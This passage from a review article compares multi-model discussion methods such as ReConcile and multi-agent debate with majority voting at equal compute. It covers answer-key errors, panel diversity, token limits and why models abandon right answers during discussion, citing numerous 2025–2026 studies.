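Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem, because the models may all be right. Ye and colleagues asked experts to review the 20 bioengineering questions that the fewest models got right, mixed with 20 that every model got right. The experts wanted to change or remove 16 of the hard questions but only 5 of the easy ones. Many of the hard ones were ambiguous or had more than one defensible answer. The scores in the table above exclude the questions that failed this review, but the experts checked only 40 of the original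 380. *The Shared Word* (2026), which tested models on Dutch word puzzles, rechecked any unreviewed "wrong" answer that had come up at least six times and added the valid ones to the key.

Wrong answer keys could produce part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Suppose 2% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, and two models answer those questions correctly. On the other questions, they err independently and choose wrong options at random. If each model is wrong on 30% of these other questions, they will give the same answer on 46% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each is wrong on only 10%, that share rises to 78%, and CAPA rises from about 0.05 to 0.16. The models share no misconceptions, but as their real errors become rarer, the wrong keys account for a larger share of the questions where both are marked wrong.

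The effect of answer-key errors varies by benchmark. In the Fermi study, an audit flagged possible key errors in 5.5% of the questions. Removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so bad keys can't explain most of the correlation between the models' errors in that study.

### A more accurate panel or a more varied one

Even if strong models tend to fail together, the Fermi results suggest that adding a weaker model that fails on different questions is unlikely to help. Fortuna and Bertalanič scored 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, and none did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Across the five-model mixtures, a team's error followed its members' average error almost exactly (correlation 0.98) and had almost no relation to how correlated those members' errors were (−0.10).

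Mixing models helped when they had similar ability. A team that mixed five such models had 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each used only one of them. The mixed team wasn't clearly better than a team made only of the best model, but mixing would have helped a user who couldn't tell which model was best.

In the bioengineering study, Ye and colleagues tried every possible panel of three, five or seven models. The best panel of five scored 92.5%, against 90.0% for the best single model, a gain of only nine questions. That panel included Qwen-3.5-0.8B, one of the smallest models in the study. Luck probably helped, because the researchers chose the winner from 20,349 possible panels of five, drawn from 21 models, using the same questions they scored it on. Ye and colleagues describe the result as an upper limit on what their search could find, not as evidence that the panel would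 do better on new questions.

Choosing models from different companies is an unreliable way to get variety. On Colombian law, models of similar ability gave the most similar answers, and Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The pattern is similar among models used as graders. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.07 between frontier and open models.

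Comparing the meaning of the models' texts, as Chen, Saha and Bansal did for ReConcile, doesn't seem to help much either in predicting which models make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou measured the similarity in meaning between 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts. The most similar pairs had an excess of shared errors of 0.141 on a CAPA-like scale, and the least similar pairs had 0.139.

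A measure based on file compression worked better. If two texts contain the same patterns, a compression program can store both in little more space than one. After Tieman and Markou corrected for how often each character appeared, the excess was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. They haven't tested whether panels chosen this way vote more accurately.

When three models vote on yes/no questions, models A and B win whenever they agree, and model C decides the vote when they disagree. Adding B and C therefore improves on A alone only if C is right more often than A on the questions where A and B disagree. Suppose A is right on 90% of questions and B on 88%, and they disagree on 10%. A must then be right on 60% of the disagreements and B on 40%, so C has to be right on more than 60% of them. A weaker model can do this, but its overall accuracy and the company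 that made it don't reliably show whether it will.

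## Discussion against voting at equal budget

The original ReConcile experiments did not show whether using the discussion calls to collect more independent answers from the same models would have worked better. Researchers have since run comparisons of this kind, including one with ReConcile itself. Discussion and voting usually scored within a point or two of each other, and voting used less compute.

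### ReConcile against a mixed vote

Parulekar and colleagues tested their version of ReConcile on four small open models: Google's Gemma-4-E4B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and OLMo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. For the mixed vote, each model answered every question three times independently. For ReConcile, each model answered once and then revised its answer in two rounds of discussion. Both methods therefore generated twelve answers per question. The researchers used 1,619 questions from seven benchmarks and repeated the experiment three times.

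ReConcile was right 69.5% of the time and the vote 69.0%. Mixture-of-Agents, with the same models in three layers, did best at 70.3%. But its score ranged from 68.7% to 72.1% across the three runs, and in one run it fell just below the vote.

ReConcile's lead over the vote is about 25 answers out of 4,857. The paper doesn't test this lead directly, but it compares ReConcile with the paper's own method, and in 640 cases exactly one of those two was right. If ReConcile and the vote differed about as often, the lead has a standard error of at least √640/4,857, or half a percentage point, so chance could easily explain it.

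The individual benchmarks differ much more than the averages:

| Benchmark | ReConcile | Mixed vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedBullets (clinical cases) | 72.6 | 67.7 | +4.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 60.3 | 57.2 | +3.1 |
| Murder mysteries | 69.5 | 66.7 | +2.8 |
| Team allocation | 68.5 | 67.6 | +0.9 |
| FOLIO (formal logic) | 85.7 | 85.4 | +0.3 |
| SARA (US tax law) | 84.8 | 85.9 | −1.1 |
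| Object placement | 46.5 | 52.0 | −5.5 |

Object placement questions ask where a character in a story would look for something. By the same rough estimate, ReConcile trails on these questions by two to four standard errors and leads on MedBullets by about two to three. The other differences are less certain.

The individual models' scores may explain the two large differences. On object placement, Qwen3-8B was right 55% of the time on its own, and the other three models were right 44% to 47% of the time. The vote kept most of Qwen's advantage, but after discussion the panel scored about the same as its three weaker members. On MedBullets, OLMo was much weaker than the other models, scoring 41% against their 63% to 69%. OLMo's three poor answers count as much as any other model's in a vote, but in a discussion OLMo can adopt a better answer. So discussion may help a panel with one weak member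 and hurt a panel with one strong member, although two benchmarks are too few to establish this.

A user who knows which model is best can instead sample only that model. In one run, Parulekar and colleagues also took twelve samples from each model separately. Gemma's twelve samples scored 60.1% on GPQA, compared with 59.1% for ReConcile.

This version of ReConcile kept the models' stated confidences but left out the convincing samples. Removing those samples from the original method lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on 100 StrategyQA questions, so the full method might have done better here.

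More careful tie-breaking could also have improved the vote's score. The vote was tied on 5.3% of the questions, and the software picked one of the tied answers at random. The researchers' method, which uses how many of the twelve explanations share the same reasoning steps, was right 8.6 points more often on those questions. That adds almost half a point to the overall score, about the size of ReConcile's lead. Weighting the independent answers by stated confidence would also break most ties, but the experiment didn't include such a vote.

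ReConcile used about twice as many tokens as the vote, and all of the increase was in input tokens. It used about 27,300 input tokens and 6,300 output tokens per question, compared with 9,000 and 6,800 for the vote. Providers usually charge more for output tokens. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, ReConcile costs about 1.4 times as much as the vote. Its rounds also have to run one after another, whereas the vote's twelve independent answers can all be generated at once.

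With ReConcile's token budget, the vote could have used about 25 answers. When the researchers varied the number of answers, the vote scored 67.4% with four, 68.3% with eight and 68.9% with twelve. The gains were shrinking, but another 13 answers could plausibly have added the missing half point.

### Eighty mixed teams and their own votes

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the comparison on a larger scale in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They formed 80 teams of three from 19 open models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. In each discussion, the three models answered independently and then each revised its answer twice, for a total of nine answers. The matching vote also used nine answers, with three independent answers from each of the same models.

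These discussions followed the basic method of Du and colleagues. The models did not state their confidence, the prompts contained no convincing samples, and a plain majority vote decided the final answer. The experiment therefore tests discussion between different models but not the parts that ReConcile adds.

On arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CSQA, discussion averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%. Voting led by 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61), and by 0.93 points on a second set of questions. Discussion won in only 83 of the 320 combinations of team and task, but many others were tied, so the median difference was zero.

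Discussion improved on the teams' first answers. In ten of the teams, a majority vote over the three first answers was right 84.6% of the time, and one round of discussion raised this to 87.2%. After three more rounds it was 87.0%. ReConcile's scores on StrategyQA had shown a similar early gain. In the full experiment, however, using the six extra calls for independent answers worked slightly better than using them for discussion.

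Larger teams did better relative to their votes. Some teams in the table include one of their models twice:

| Team | Discussion | Vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, the stronger one twice | 83.0 | 85.7 | −2.7 |
| Two models, the weaker one twice | 79.8 | 81.4 | −1.6 |
| Three models | 88.4 | 89.4 | −1.0 |
| Four models, the strongest one twice | 91.9 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| Four models, the weakest one twice | 90.5 | 90.0 | +0.6 |

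Ferreira and colleagues point out that the least diverse teams had the largest deficit and the most diverse teams had none. But the four-model teams were also more accurate than the two-model teams, so the strength of their members could explain the trend just as well. The three-model teams help separate diversity from strength, because they all have the same number of models. With discussion, teams of three strong models did 0.4 points better than with voting, while teams of one middling and two weak models did 2.9 points worse. This suggests that strength explains the trend, though teams of three weak models lost only 1.1 points.

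Discussion did best on MMLU, where four-model teams with two copies of the weakest model scored 2.8 points higher by discussing than by voting. This was discussion's only clear win among twenty combinations of team type and task, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy working alone increased the vote's lead over the three-model discussions to 1.35 points. Weights calculated from the first set of questions gave the same lead on the second set. Calculating these weights requires questions with known answers, while ReConcile can use the models' stated confidences without them.

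The choice of formula matters here. The ideal weight for two-option questions, log(p/(1 − p)), goes wrong when there are more options. On a five-option question, it gives a model that is right 40% of the time a weight of log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. Its vote would count against its own answer, even though it is right twice as often as a model that guesses. For K options, Ferreira and colleagues use

log(p(K − 1)/(1 − p))

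which gives the same model a weight of log(0.4 × 4/0.6) = 0.98. With the two-option formula, the votes lost their lead over discussion. With the corrected one, they beat the three-model discussions by 1.11 points.

Mixed teams often outperformed their best member. In 19 combinations of team and task, a weak or middling team scored at least ten points above its best member after discussion. In those cases, voting beat the best member by an average of 16.4 points and discussion by 13.5. A user with several small models can therefore get most or all of this benefit by voting, without discussion.

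### When a token limit decides the result

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including the question, the other models' answers and its own reply. Five of the models in the study write very long reasoning, and Ferreira and colleagues first ran them with windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. In later rounds, the other models' answers filled the window and left no room for a reply. The scoring software counted the empty replies as wrong. With seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, at least 93% of the final replies on GSM8K and MMLU were empty.

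Across 276 comparisons between copies of one model, discussion initially scored 1.84 points below voting. The deficit fell to 0.06 points after the researchers reran the affected tests with a window of about 131,000 tokens. They say their headline figures use corrected runs, but they give the size of the correction only for copies of one model.

A limit on answer length had the opposite effect on GPQA. Eight reasoning models could write only 4,096 tokens per answer, which often cut off their independent answers before they reached a conclusion. Models in a discussion could read the others' conclusions and finish sooner. Under this limit, discussion led voting by 3.2 points. With a limit ten times as high, voting scored 54.9% and discussion 54.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

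When three models can each write up to 40,000 tokens, the prompts for the third round reach 100,000 to 112,000 tokens, which leaves too little space even in the larger window for another answer of that length. A fair test therefore has to give both methods the same number of calls and check that both had room to finish their answers.

### Discussions between copies of one model

With copies of one model, there is no difference in members' training that a discussion could exploit. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 models this way, comparing three copies over three rounds with nine independent samples. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

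| Task | One answer | Discussion | Vote over nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CSQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Discussion clearly beat a single answer, the baseline many earlier papers reported, on three of the tasks. It did not beat voting by more than a point on any of them, and it did worse than voting on CSQA. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but discussion used 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long.

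Choi and colleagues compared a vote over five independent answers with several forms of discussion between five copies of the same model. Each discussion generated at least ten answers, so discussion had the larger budget. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% across seven question sets, and the best form of discussion averaged 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote averaged 72.4% and the best form of discussion 69.9%.

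For Qwen, voting beat discussion only because of arithmetic. The vote got 99% of the arithmetic questions right, while the discussion that scored best overall got 76%, below the 81% for a single answer. On the other six question sets, the same discussion averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. Llama's vote still led by more than two points when arithmetic was excluded. Overall, five votes did about as well as discussion or better while using at most half as many answers, but discussion did not do worse on every kind of question.

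The researchers also changed the rules to keep the copies closer to the majority. In one version, a copy whose answer matched the previous round's majority had to keep it. This raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the score from majority voting. Most of the improvement was on arithmetic, where ordinary discussion had done badly.

Giving the copies different roles is an easy way to make a panel more varied. Choi and colleagues had one model play roles such as mathematician, lawyer and programmer. On GSM8K, a vote among these roles scored 93.7%, and the best discussion scored 89.0%. On questions about professional medicine, the best discussion scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. Ferreira and colleagues used more extreme personas, such as a Zen master who communicates in riddles, which lowered the average accuracy of discussion on CSQA from 78.3% to 73.9%.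 Three nearly identical personas lowered it even more than three very different ones. Playing a role seems to make small models somewhat less accurate, and it doesn't give them the different knowledge that separately trained models may have.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested a wider range of methods, though not ReConcile. They ran five discussion methods in 36 settings, pairing each of four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1) with each of nine benchmarks. Each discussion used about six calls, but none of the five methods clearly beat a single answer with step-by-step reasoning in more than 20% of the settings. Self-consistency did even better than the single answer in most of the settings where voting was possible.

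Part of this result comes from the prompts. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini scored 65.3% with a plain prompt and 80.7% when told to think step by step. The basic discussion method, which doesn't include that instruction, reached 74.7%, so discussion improved on the plain prompt by about nine points, compared with 15 for the one-sentence instruction. A test of discussion alone would give both methods the same instruction. Two of the discussion methods scored higher when Zhang and colleagues added it to them.

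The paper's table shows that, with GPT-4o mini, the basic discussion method tied with step-by-step prompting on one benchmark and beat it on both maths benchmarks, including 75.4% against 72.9% on MATH. Yet the paper's summary describes the method as worse on all nine benchmarks. Self-consistency, which uses voting, scored 74.0% on MATH, so discussion may have had a small advantage over voting there.

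### Why beating an average is not enough

Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about mixing models. Their mixed version randomly picks GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B each time a participant in the discussion answers. With this change, the basic discussion method averaged 76.7% across the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% using GPT-4o mini alone and 69.9% using Llama alone.

The paper reports this as a 6.4% gain relative to the average of the two single-model discussions. It also reports a 5.8% gain over the average of the two models' step-by-step scores, which was 72.5%. But GPT-4o mini with step-by-step prompting averaged 77.0% by itself, slightly more than the mixed discussion. A user who always chose that model would also gain about 6% over the 72.5% average, without any mixing or discussion.

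On the seven benchmarks that allow voting, self-consistency with GPT-4o mini averaged 80.4% and the mixed discussion 80.0%. The mixed discussion used the plainer prompt, so it might have come out ahead with a better one. Even then, the experiment couldn't show whether the discussion had helped, because the two models are good at different things and a vote over their independent answers could also benefit from that. Zhang and colleagues show that a discussion between two different models can beat a discussion between copies of either one. To show that it beats a mixed vote, they would have needed to compare it with a vote over six independent answers, three from each model.

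*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) tests ReConcile on medical tasks but also omits this comparison. Its panel for text questions was DeepSeek-V3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. On 200 questions from MedQA, a medical licensing benchmark, ReConcile scored 78.0%, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.3% with one step-by-step answer and 89.9% with self-consistency. On PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, ReConcile scored 77.9% and self-consistency scored 83.4%.

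ReConcile was a poor choice for someone who already had DeepSeek-V3, at least on MedQA. But the results don't show whether the discussion or the two Qwen models caused the loss in accuracy, because Zhu and colleagues don't report a vote over the same panel or each Qwen model's score alone on these questions. MedAgents, a discussion method that used only copies of DeepSeek-V3, reached 85.3% on MedQA, which suggests that the weaker models in ReConcile's panel were part of the problem.

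ReConcile also scored 49.0% on multiple-choice questions about pathology images, while Qwen-VL-Max, one of the models on its panel, scored 66.9% with a single answer and no step-by-step instruction. This 18-point gap is hard to explain by ordinary disagreement and could mean that something went wrong in the implementation.

ReConcile looked better at predicting whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The score is the chance that a method gives a higher risk to a patient who returned than to one who did not. ReConcile scored 68.9%, compared with 62.7% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. The study doesn't include a plain average of the three models' estimates, which might have improved the ranking as much. A small neural network trained on hospital records did better than any of the language models, scoring 82.5%.

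### A small win for discussion

Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, found that discussion beat voting on a task where the model infers a property of a product, such as the shape of a pendant, from its photograph and title. In the main comparison, two copies of GPT-4o scored 87.9% after five rounds of discussion, compared with 86.7% for a vote over ten independent answers and 85.7% for a single answer. The discussion and the vote each used ten calls.

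However, Huang and Caragea tried every number of rounds from two to five, and the 87.9% combines the best result for each of five product categories, so it is not the score of a five-round discussion. Another table in the paper lists 86.8% for exactly five rounds, only 0.1 points above the vote. (The category scores in that row average 87.2%, so at least one number must be wrong.) Five copies over two rounds, which also make ten calls, scored 86.2%, half a point below the vote.

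A shorter discussion compares better with voting. Two copies that each answered once and revised once scored 87.4% with four calls. Over three repeated runs, they averaged 87.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Four answers with discussion beat ten independent ones by about 0.7 points, or 12 products out of 1,610. The lead is small, but the discussion used less than half as many calls.

The task may suit discussion because one model can point out a detail that another has missed. In an example with two other models, Phi-3.5 answered that a pendant was round. Llama 3.2 answered that it was oval, because it was taller than it was wide and the title gave a length of 23.25 mm. A vote would have been tied, but after reading Llama 3.2's response, Phi-3.5 changed its answer to oval.

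### Stronger models and longer answers

Small models suit these experiments because they are cheap enough to run thousands of times and still make plenty of mistakes. On easy benchmarks such as GSM8K, frontier models score so close to perfect that, as Ferreira and colleagues argue, discussion has nothing to improve. Harder benchmarks leave more room. On MMLU-Pro, the best of Josef Chen's 15 models still missed 12% of the questions that at least one of the others got right, so discussion could improve its score considerably if the models could recognise right answers.

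More capable models may be better at telling good arguments from bad ones, which tests on small models can't measure. In the available comparisons, voting's advantage seems to shrink as models improve. Discussion between strong models slightly beat their vote in the three-model teams. When Choi and colleagues used the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the best discussion scored 94.0% on GSM8K and the vote 94.3%, and the two tied at 86.7% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The GSM8K result is a little odd because a single answer from this model scored only 75.7%, well below the 7B version's 87.1%. The scoring software may have been unable to read some of its answers, a problem that both voting and discussion can fix. All these models are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

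Short-answer benchmarks also favour voting, which has no simple equivalent for a biography or a summary. Ferreira and colleagues tested 40 biographies of computer scientists and had other language models check each claim against a reference article. Among the claims the judges could check, 55.6% were correct after discussion and 64.6% in nine independent biographies. But the second figure pools the claims from all nine texts. A user normally wants one biography, so someone would still have to choose one text or merge them, and the score doesn't include that step.

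Choi and colleagues tested discussion on news summaries, scoring each summary by how many words it shared with one written by a person. The best copy scored 27.6 before discussion and 28.3 after three rounds. Word overlap is a weak measure of whether a summary is accurate or useful, so even a larger change would be hard to interpret.

A discussion transcript may be useful to the reader even when the final answer is no better, and benchmark accuracy doesn't measure this. Parulekar and colleagues asked 18 graduate students to find the main reason for an answer and the point where the models disagreed. The students took a median of 4.4 minutes with a discussion transcript and 5.1 minutes with twelve separate explanations and a vote count. They were right about equally often, 79% of the time with the transcript and 82% with the separate explanations.

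In all these comparisons, every model had the same question and material. Discussion could have a larger advantage when one model has a document or test result that the others lack, because voting doesn't share that information. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier research found the clearest benefits from debate when one side knew more than the other. AgentVerse, one of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested, gives its members new information by running the programs they write and showing them the results. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, it scored 85.6% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 78.0% for a single step-by-step answer. None of the other four discussion methods, which didn't run the programs, beat the single answer.

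## What happens to answers during discussion

Discussion and voting often end with similar scores, even though many answers can change during discussion. A model that reads other answers may correct its own mistake or switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Discussion helps when the first kind of change is more common than the second.

### Counting the changes

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right before a round of discussion. If the models correct 20% of the wrong answers and abandon 15% of the right ones, they make 8 corrective changes and 9 harmful ones, and 59 answers are right afterwards. The correction rate was higher, but there were more right answers to lose. If a share p of the answers is right, accuracy rises only when

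correction rate / abandonment rate > p/(1 − p)

The correction rate has to be more than 1.5 times the abandonment rate at 60% accuracy, and more than nine times at 90% accuracy.

Discussion may increase the number of right answers among the models without changing the team's vote. Suppose five models answer 20 yes/no questions. On 12 questions, four models are right and one is wrong. On the other 8, one is right and four are wrong, so 56 of the 100 answers are right. If the lone model always switches to the majority's answer, there are 12 corrective changes and 8 harmful ones, and 60 answers are now right. The vote is right on the same 12 questions before and after the discussion. The vote can also get worse while individual answers improve, because one harmful change reverses the vote on a question where three models were right and two were wrong, while one corrective change has no effect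 on the vote where the split was four to one.

### Revising with and without other answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of reading other answers from the effect of simply trying again. They used teams of ten copies of one small model, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each copy answered once and then revised its answer twice, under one of three conditions:

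- In a discussion, it read the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened explanations.
- In a control for longer prompts, it read explanations that copies had written for unrelated problems.
- In the other control, it saw only its own previous answer.

The most frequent final answer won in every condition. GSM-Hard takes school maths problems and replaces the numbers with larger, unusual ones. MMLU-Hard consists of five difficult MMLU subjects, such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives team accuracy in percent:

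| Benchmark | Model | Discussion | Unrelated explanations | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral 3 8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral 3 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Revising alone beat discussion in every row, and discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Discussion would have looked much better if it had been compared only with a single answer. Qwen scored 25.6% on GSM-Hard with one answer, and discussion more than doubled that score, but so did both controls. The first prompt asked for at most four lines of reasoning, so the revisions probably gave the model more room to reason. On MMLU-Hard, one copy of Qwen with a longer limit and an instruction to check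 its work also scored 66.7%, using about a tenth of the tokens that the ten copies used when revising alone.

Some of the gaps are less certain than the paper suggests. Only Qwen's GSM-Hard test used the full 1,017 problems. The others used 100 questions three times each, and the significance tests count these as 300 separate questions. In three runs on MMLU-Hard, Qwen scored 63%, 65% and 54% with discussion and 68%, 64% and 68% when revising alone, an average deficit of six points for discussion. At a higher temperature, discussion scored slightly higher. Ministral's 28-point deficit on GSM-Hard is far too large to dismiss.

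### Three ways to lose a right answer

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the losses to three failures. In one, which they call sycophantic conformity, a copy drops its own reasoning and adopts the majority's answer. They report a rate of up to 85.5%, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. However, the measure appears to count every copy whose answer matches the most common one, including copies that gave it from the start. About 87% of Qwen's copies already gave their team's most common answer before any discussion, so the rate was bound to be high. For Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, the reported rate was 97.4% in a round when only 2.2% of the copies changed their answers.

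Agreement levels are better evidence of conformity. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of Qwen's copies gave the most common answer after discussion, compared with 81.7% after revising alone, and the teams that discussed were less accurate.

In the second failure, contextual fragility, a model gives up a right answer after reading other copies' reasoning. In the last round on GSM-Hard, Ministral abandoned 70% of its right answers. Its copies also agreed less after discussion than after revising alone, so they weren't simply following a majority. Over the three runs, they solved 100 problems only when revising alone and 17 only through discussion. On 56 of those 100 problems, most of the copies had been right before the discussion began. On MMLU-Hard, Ministral abandoned only 14.8% of its right answers.

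A tight length limit at first made Ministral look fragile on MMLU-Hard too. With 350 tokens per reply, 82% of its final replies in the discussion ended before reaching an answer, and discussion scored 26 points lower than revising alone. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the gap to about three points.

In the third failure, consensus collapse, at least one copy has the right answer but the copies vote for another. It is measured as the percentage of problems that at least one copy gets right minus the team's accuracy. This gap reached 32.3 points for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where at least one copy was right on 53.0% of problems and the team on 20.7%. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger for all three models when they revised alone (for Llama, 41.7 points alone and 24.3 after discussion), so discussion is not usually the cause. Varied answers often include the right one by luck, so the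 gap partly measures how much the copies disagree.

The paper's further claim that the vote wasted gains made by individual copies doesn't hold on MMLU-Hard, where neither Qwen nor Ministral made a net gain. Qwen corrected 18.9% of its wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of its right ones. Because about 60 of every 100 answers were right, these rates amount to roughly 8 changes in each direction per 100 answers. Ministral's rates, 17.7% and 14.8%, amount to about 7 corrections and 9 harmful changes.

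These results come mostly from older small models. With Qwen3-8B, discussion raised accuracy on MMLU-Hard from 86% to 90%, while revising alone raised it to 87%. The difference is three questions out of 100, but it suggests that the failures are not inevitable.

### Following the reasons or the majority

A model may switch to the majority's answer because of the reasons given for it, or only because of how many other models gave it. It might also have changed its answer without seeing the others. Shu (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*. Seven models from different companies judged whether computer programs were correct. One round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved towards the majority the models were shown.

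Shu then asked the models to reconsider without seeing any other verdict, and this produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. Many of the models that joined the majority would probably have done so just by reconsidering. Showing them the others' verdicts without reasons produced 91.5% of the rise. The verdicts themselves also influenced the models, since 89.5% of the changes went towards the majority even when Shu showed them random verdicts. The main results cover only the 291 of 600 programs on which every model gave a readable verdict in every round. These were easier than the rest, so the models may behave differently on harder ones.

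Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested at what point a model changes its answer. They let each of three copies of a model read the others' responses, then forced it to answer before it could write any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the changes in discussion were already settled at this point, compared with 22.3% when the model reconsidered alone. The difference was similar for a Gemma model and smaller for Llama 3.1 8B. The reasoning a model writes after reading the others' responses may therefore often justify a choice it has already made. The arguments it read can still influence that choice, and Batra and colleagues found that the reasoning in a message generally had more influence than the bare answer.

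A model that changes a right answer to a wrong one may also be very sure of the new answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that gave up a right answer under pressure assigned the new wrong one an average probability of 0.92, up from 0.06. These probabilities were read from the models rather than stated by them, but if stated confidence behaves similarly, ReConcile's weights would not filter out such changes.

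### Panels of unequal strength

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested panels of three drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the much weaker Mistral 7B. They compared a vote over the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion. The table shows how many points discussion added or took away in the mixed panels:

| Panel | CSQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
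| Two GPT, one Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |

Discussion did worse than the first vote in 15 of these 21 cases, even though it used three times as many answers. Two Llamas lost seven to eight points on every benchmark when they discussed with one Mistral, despite outnumbering the weaker model. Wynn and colleagues found that models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member shared it. Telling the models they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not reduce these changes.

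Mixing models wasn't the main cause of the losses, however. Panels of three identical models lost 2.5 points on average, while mixed panels lost 2.0. Three copies of Llama and three copies of Mistral both did badly, but three copies of GPT-4o mini barely changed. The panel with one of each model gained on two benchmarks, probably because the two weaker models often outvoted GPT-4o mini at first and sometimes switched to its answer during discussion. A user would still have done better with GPT-4o mini alone, which scored 82.6% on MMLU, compared with 63.4% for the panel after discussion.

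### Logic puzzles with large gains

Discussion did much better in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025). In its puzzles, models must work out from characters' statements who always tells the truth, who always lies and who may do either. In panels of mostly different models, the share of four-character puzzles solved rose from 17% in the first vote to 69% after discussion, and the share of eight-character puzzles solved rose from 3% to 36%. The first vote on the four-character puzzles was less accurate than the average member, who solved 35%. This can happen when two weak models outvote a strong one, and it leaves a lot of room for discussion to help.

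Part of the gain may come from extra work. The panel discussed one character at a time, and each model reconsidered its answer after every character. Wu and colleagues did not test models that went through the same steps alone, or a vote that used the same amount of computation. When the panel had no majority on a character, a supervisor such as GPT-5 decided, which could also have raised the final score.

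In a regression on 745 results, the strongest predictor of success was how many roles the panel had right at the start. Panels that started ten percentage points higher finished about six points higher, other things being equal. Panels that began without a clear majority finished 8.5 points higher than similar panels that began with one. Neither showing the models each other's confidence nor adding a second pass through the puzzle made a clear difference. Four-member panels did better than three-member panels, but the fourth member was the strongest model available, so size may not have been the reason.

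A model's ability mattered most when the majority was wrong. Models that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Among those that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%.

Wu and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of each argument. Models that followed highly rated arguments were right over 90% of the time, while those that didn't were, in most cases, right less than 55% of the time. This fits the idea that good arguments lead models to correct their answers, but DeepSeek-R1 may have rated some arguments higher partly because their conclusions were correct.

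### Changing the starting answers or the rules

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* tests its two remedies, a varied start and trained confidence, on teams of five copies. The varied start uses the five most varied of ten sampled answers. The table averages the published accuracies over six benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary discussion | 70.3 | 66.7 |
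| Varied start | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied start and trained confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Both remedies turned a discussion that lost to the vote into one that beat it by about one to two points. But the vote used only five answers, while five rounds with a varied start require 30, and the confidence method also needs training. Another version, which trained models to pick the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence, scored 74.0% and 70.0% with a varied start. Comparing it with the last row of the table suggests that confidence itself added one or two points.

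The varied start raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama, but it did little to improve the final answers. On the full MMLU benchmark, both models scored about two points below the vote when they used a varied start without trained confidence, probably because many of the rare answers it brought in were wrong. In ordinary discussions, the correlation between the variety of starting answers and the gain from discussion was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

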